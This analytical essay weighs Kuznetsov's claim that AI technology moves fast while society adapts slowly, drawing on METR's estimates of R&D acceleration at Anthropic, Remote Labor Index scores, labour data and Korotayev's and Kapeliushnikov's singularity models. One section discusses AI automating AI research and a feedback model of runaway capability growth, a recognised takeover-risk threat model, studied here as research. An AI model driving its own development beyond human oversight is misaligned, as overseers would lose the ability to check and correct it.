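The comparison with slavery assumes that an AI can be wronged. That was always true of enslaved people, whatever their owners believed, but it is uncertain for AI. Three of Kuznetsov's four conditions concern what a system can do, and an engineer could check for them. The fourth is awareness, and the Russian verb he used, *осознавать*, can mean either that a system has accurate information about its own situation or that it consciously experiences it. Many philosophers think that only conscious experience would give an AI a claim to moral concern,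 because a system that feels nothing cannot suffer from being owned. Others would give weight to its goals even if it felt nothing. Kuznetsov did not choose between these views.

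## Does the evidence support fast technology and slow social change?

Kuznetsov compares the speed of technological change with the speed of social change, but researchers measure technological change far better. They test new AI systems soon after release, but nobody has a similar test of how far firms, courts and hospitals have reorganised around AI. Most of the social evidence therefore concerns jobs and spending, which are only part of what he means by social change.

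### How fast AI is improving

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a rare outside study of how fast an AI company is progressing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that, on tasks with clearly defined goals, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

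According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of tasks with checkable answers have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

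METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Still, even the lowest estimate gives no sign of a slowdown.

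Progress looks weaker where success is hard to check. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One new task was to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

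The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to ordinary work. It contains 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. According to The Decoder, human graders compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

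The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. By July 2026 the best score was about 16%, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Better models account for only part of the rise to July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the index's makers also improved the software around the models. One AI agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. The July leader also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

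The index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, which supports Kuznetsov's claim that technology is changing fast. But it measures what AI could do for a client, not how many clients let AI do that work. His claim that social change is slow has to be tested by comparing what AI can do with how much people use it.

### What jobs and spending show

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled, but unemployment was still low by historical standards. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even if all the layoffs attributed to AI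 were American, they would make up at most about one in 300.

The layoff count can miss a large effect, because a company can cut jobs without laying anyone off if it stops hiring junior staff or doesn't replace people who leave. The count also excludes freelancers who lose clients, though they do the kind of work that the Remote Labor Index covers. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job.

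It can also overstate the effect, because blaming AI for job cuts sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend.

The model that scored 41.3% came out on 9 November, so the November jobs figures could hardly reflect its effects. They are better evidence about older, much weaker systems.

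Spending has moved faster than employment. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers are clearly buying AI without a decade's delay. But Kuznetsov places the long delay later, when institutions reorganise, and revenue doesn't measure that reorganisation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found early signs of such change. Demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and AI-related projects had larger budgets.

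AI may also have had little effect on jobs because it is less useful than its test scores suggest, rather than because institutions are slow. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models for the tests. At their own research group, Epoch AI, the leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements on real work tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, and none met the group's standard for employees. An employer who keeps a person in such a job isn't resisting technology. Evidence for Kuznetsov's claim would have to come from jobs that AI can do in full but that society takes years to let it do, and the 2026 figures cannot be used to separate those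 jobs from the ones AI can't yet do.

### A fast laboratory in a slow society

Even if society changes slowly, that may not slow AI research. An AI company can use its models to build better ones, which requires only a few laboratories to adopt them.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Such a large change in the company's main work within six months is a difficult case for the view that institutions always need ten years to change, although Anthropic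 is unusually young and keen on its own product.

Code output and research output are different measures. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used an earlier figure that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output more than doubled. Colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

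Whether this feeds on itself depends on one quantity. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = kA^(1+β)

k stands for everything the outside world supplies, such as chips, electricity and money. β is the strength of the feedback, which is how much improvements in AI speed up research minus how much harder the next improvement is to find. If β is zero, A grows exponentially. If β is negative, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If β is positive, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A would become infinite at a finite date, so in practice something would have to stop it before then.

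The value of β is unknown. In July 2026 METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A doubling of the pace at one company doesn't answer that question, because a new training method could raise the pace once without making β positive. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

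No source has Kuznetsov answering this objection, so this reply is reconstructed from his other views. A laboratory can write software in days, but running it takes power stations and chip factories, which people still have to build. A new drug needs trials, a robot needs a production line, and voters can object to both. Society therefore limits both k and what leaves the laboratory.

Law already does some of this. According to 新智元, US export controls interrupted the July tests of the leading model on the Remote Labor Index, leaving 22 of the 240 projects unfinished. Anthropic also restricts its own product, offering the version with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards only to organisations that apply for access.

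The reply makes a stronger case that social change is slow than that technological change is. If β is positive, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with the chips it already has, and better AI may help engineers design factories and power plants. Vinge's singularity requires only the first superhuman mind, even if the public can't use it. If a laboratory advances quickly while society changes slowly, the gap between them will probably widen. That outcome is closer to the privileged "valleys" of Kuznetsov's 2016 chapter than to the gradual repair he described in 2026.

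### Korotayev: a singularity that marks a slowdown

Two Russian scholars have studied the singularity with more formal methods than Kuznetsov, and both doubt that it will produce a runaway acceleration soon. Andrey Korotayev works on the mathematics of long-run history. In *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* ("The 21st-century singularity in the context of Big History"), Korotayev (2018) took a list of milestones that Kurzweil had used, from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He divided one year by each gap between milestones to get the number of milestones per year, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was

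y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the rate of milestones in year t. For 1929 the formula gives one about every 49 years, for 2019 one about every five years, and for 2028 two a year. In 2029 it breaks down, because nobody can divide by zero. This is a hyperbola, not the exponential curve that Kurzweil described, and an exponential curve never reaches such a point. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.999). A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027.

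Korotayev reads 2029 as a sign of a turning point, after which global development will slow over the long term. He does not expect infinite progress that year.

His weakest assumption is that the milestones reflect the pace of history rather than the habits of the people who list them. Suppose a person remembers recent events in more detail, so that the gap after each milestone is about half the time since it happened. The rate of milestones is then 2 divided by the milestone's age, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, whatever the true pace of change. The formula would also break down close to the list-maker's lifetime. Panov's list used different sources, but it could share this bias.

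Population figures don't have this problem. Korotayev notes that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%, so population growth departed from the curve decades before that date, as Korotayev's reading would suggest.

AI progress has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, by how well they predicted results withheld from the fitting, which is a harder test than matching known data. Three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, though they cover only a few years and one technology.

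Korotayev's slowdown would give Kuznetsov's argument little support, because it would make the wave of innovation that Kuznetsov expects around mid-century less likely to arrive on time.

### Kapeliushnikov: no sign in the economy

The labour economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025) asks what would happen to economic growth if AI reached human level. His preprint, *Искусственный интеллект и проблема сингулярности в экономике* ("Artificial intelligence and the problem of the singularity in economics"), reviews growth models and the arguments on both sides. He defines an economic singularity as growth of at least 20–30% a year, compared with the 2–3% that leading countries have averaged for about 150 years. No country has grown by 30% a year for long, even during an industrial revolution.

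Such growth would require fast adoption as well as fast invention. Electrification took developed countries about 70 years, and Kapeliushnikov notes that it would take seven in an economy moving ten times as fast. Kuznetsov's doubts apply to the speed of adoption.

Kapeliushnikov concludes that explosive growth, if it ever comes, will not come soon. His theoretical reason is Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of the sectors with the fastest productivity growth to shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose AI makes half the economy grow by 30% a year while the rest grows by 2%. Total growth is 16% at first. But the output of the fast half becomes cheap, and if its share of spending falls to a tenth, total growth drops to just under 5%. His empirical reason is that the main economic indicators would already be showing unusual changes if a singularity were close.

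The second reason is weaker because it assumes that economic data would show the change early. If AI transforms AI research first, the change could be well advanced at a few companies before it appears in national accounts. His evidence is also dated. He cites economist William Nordhaus's 2021 remark that AI had made no scientific discoveries, but in 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

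The first reason is stronger, but it conflicts with his own assumption that human-level AI will arrive sooner or later. He notes that people usually take the term to include robots for physical work, from plumbing to childcare. With such robots, few sectors would have to stay slow. Baumol's effect would then depend on scarce land and energy, which he names as limits, or on customers who insist on a human being and laws that require one. If it depends on customers and laws, his position is close to Kuznetsov's.

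### What to look for by about 2040

Kuznetsov expects the new order to settle between about 2036 and 2041, so 2040 is a reasonable time to check. The check works only if AI becomes good enough to do most jobs. If scores on tests such as the Remote Labor Index stall well short of that, we will learn little about society from slow social change. Kuznetsov gave no thresholds, so the ones below are suggestions.

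| What to observe | For Kuznetsov | Against Kuznetsov |
|---|---|---|
| Time between AI that can do a job reliably and its routine use in hospitals, courts and factories | About ten years or more | Two or three years |
| Growth of the world economy | Faster than today, but below 10% a year | 20% or more for several years |
| Rules and institutions for AI | Stable in most large economies by 2036–2041 | Stable by 2030, or still in upheaval in 2041 |
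| AI research | Shortages of power or chips, or new laws, visibly slow it | It accelerates for years despite them |
| Ten-year forecasts made in 2030 | About as accurate as earlier ones | Far less accurate, as Vinge's argument implies |

The third row is the hardest test for Kuznetsov, because he could be wrong in either direction. Ordinary economic growth would only weakly support his view, since Korotayev and Kapeliushnikov don't expect explosive growth either. The first row would be the most informative test, but someone would have to start recording the dates now.
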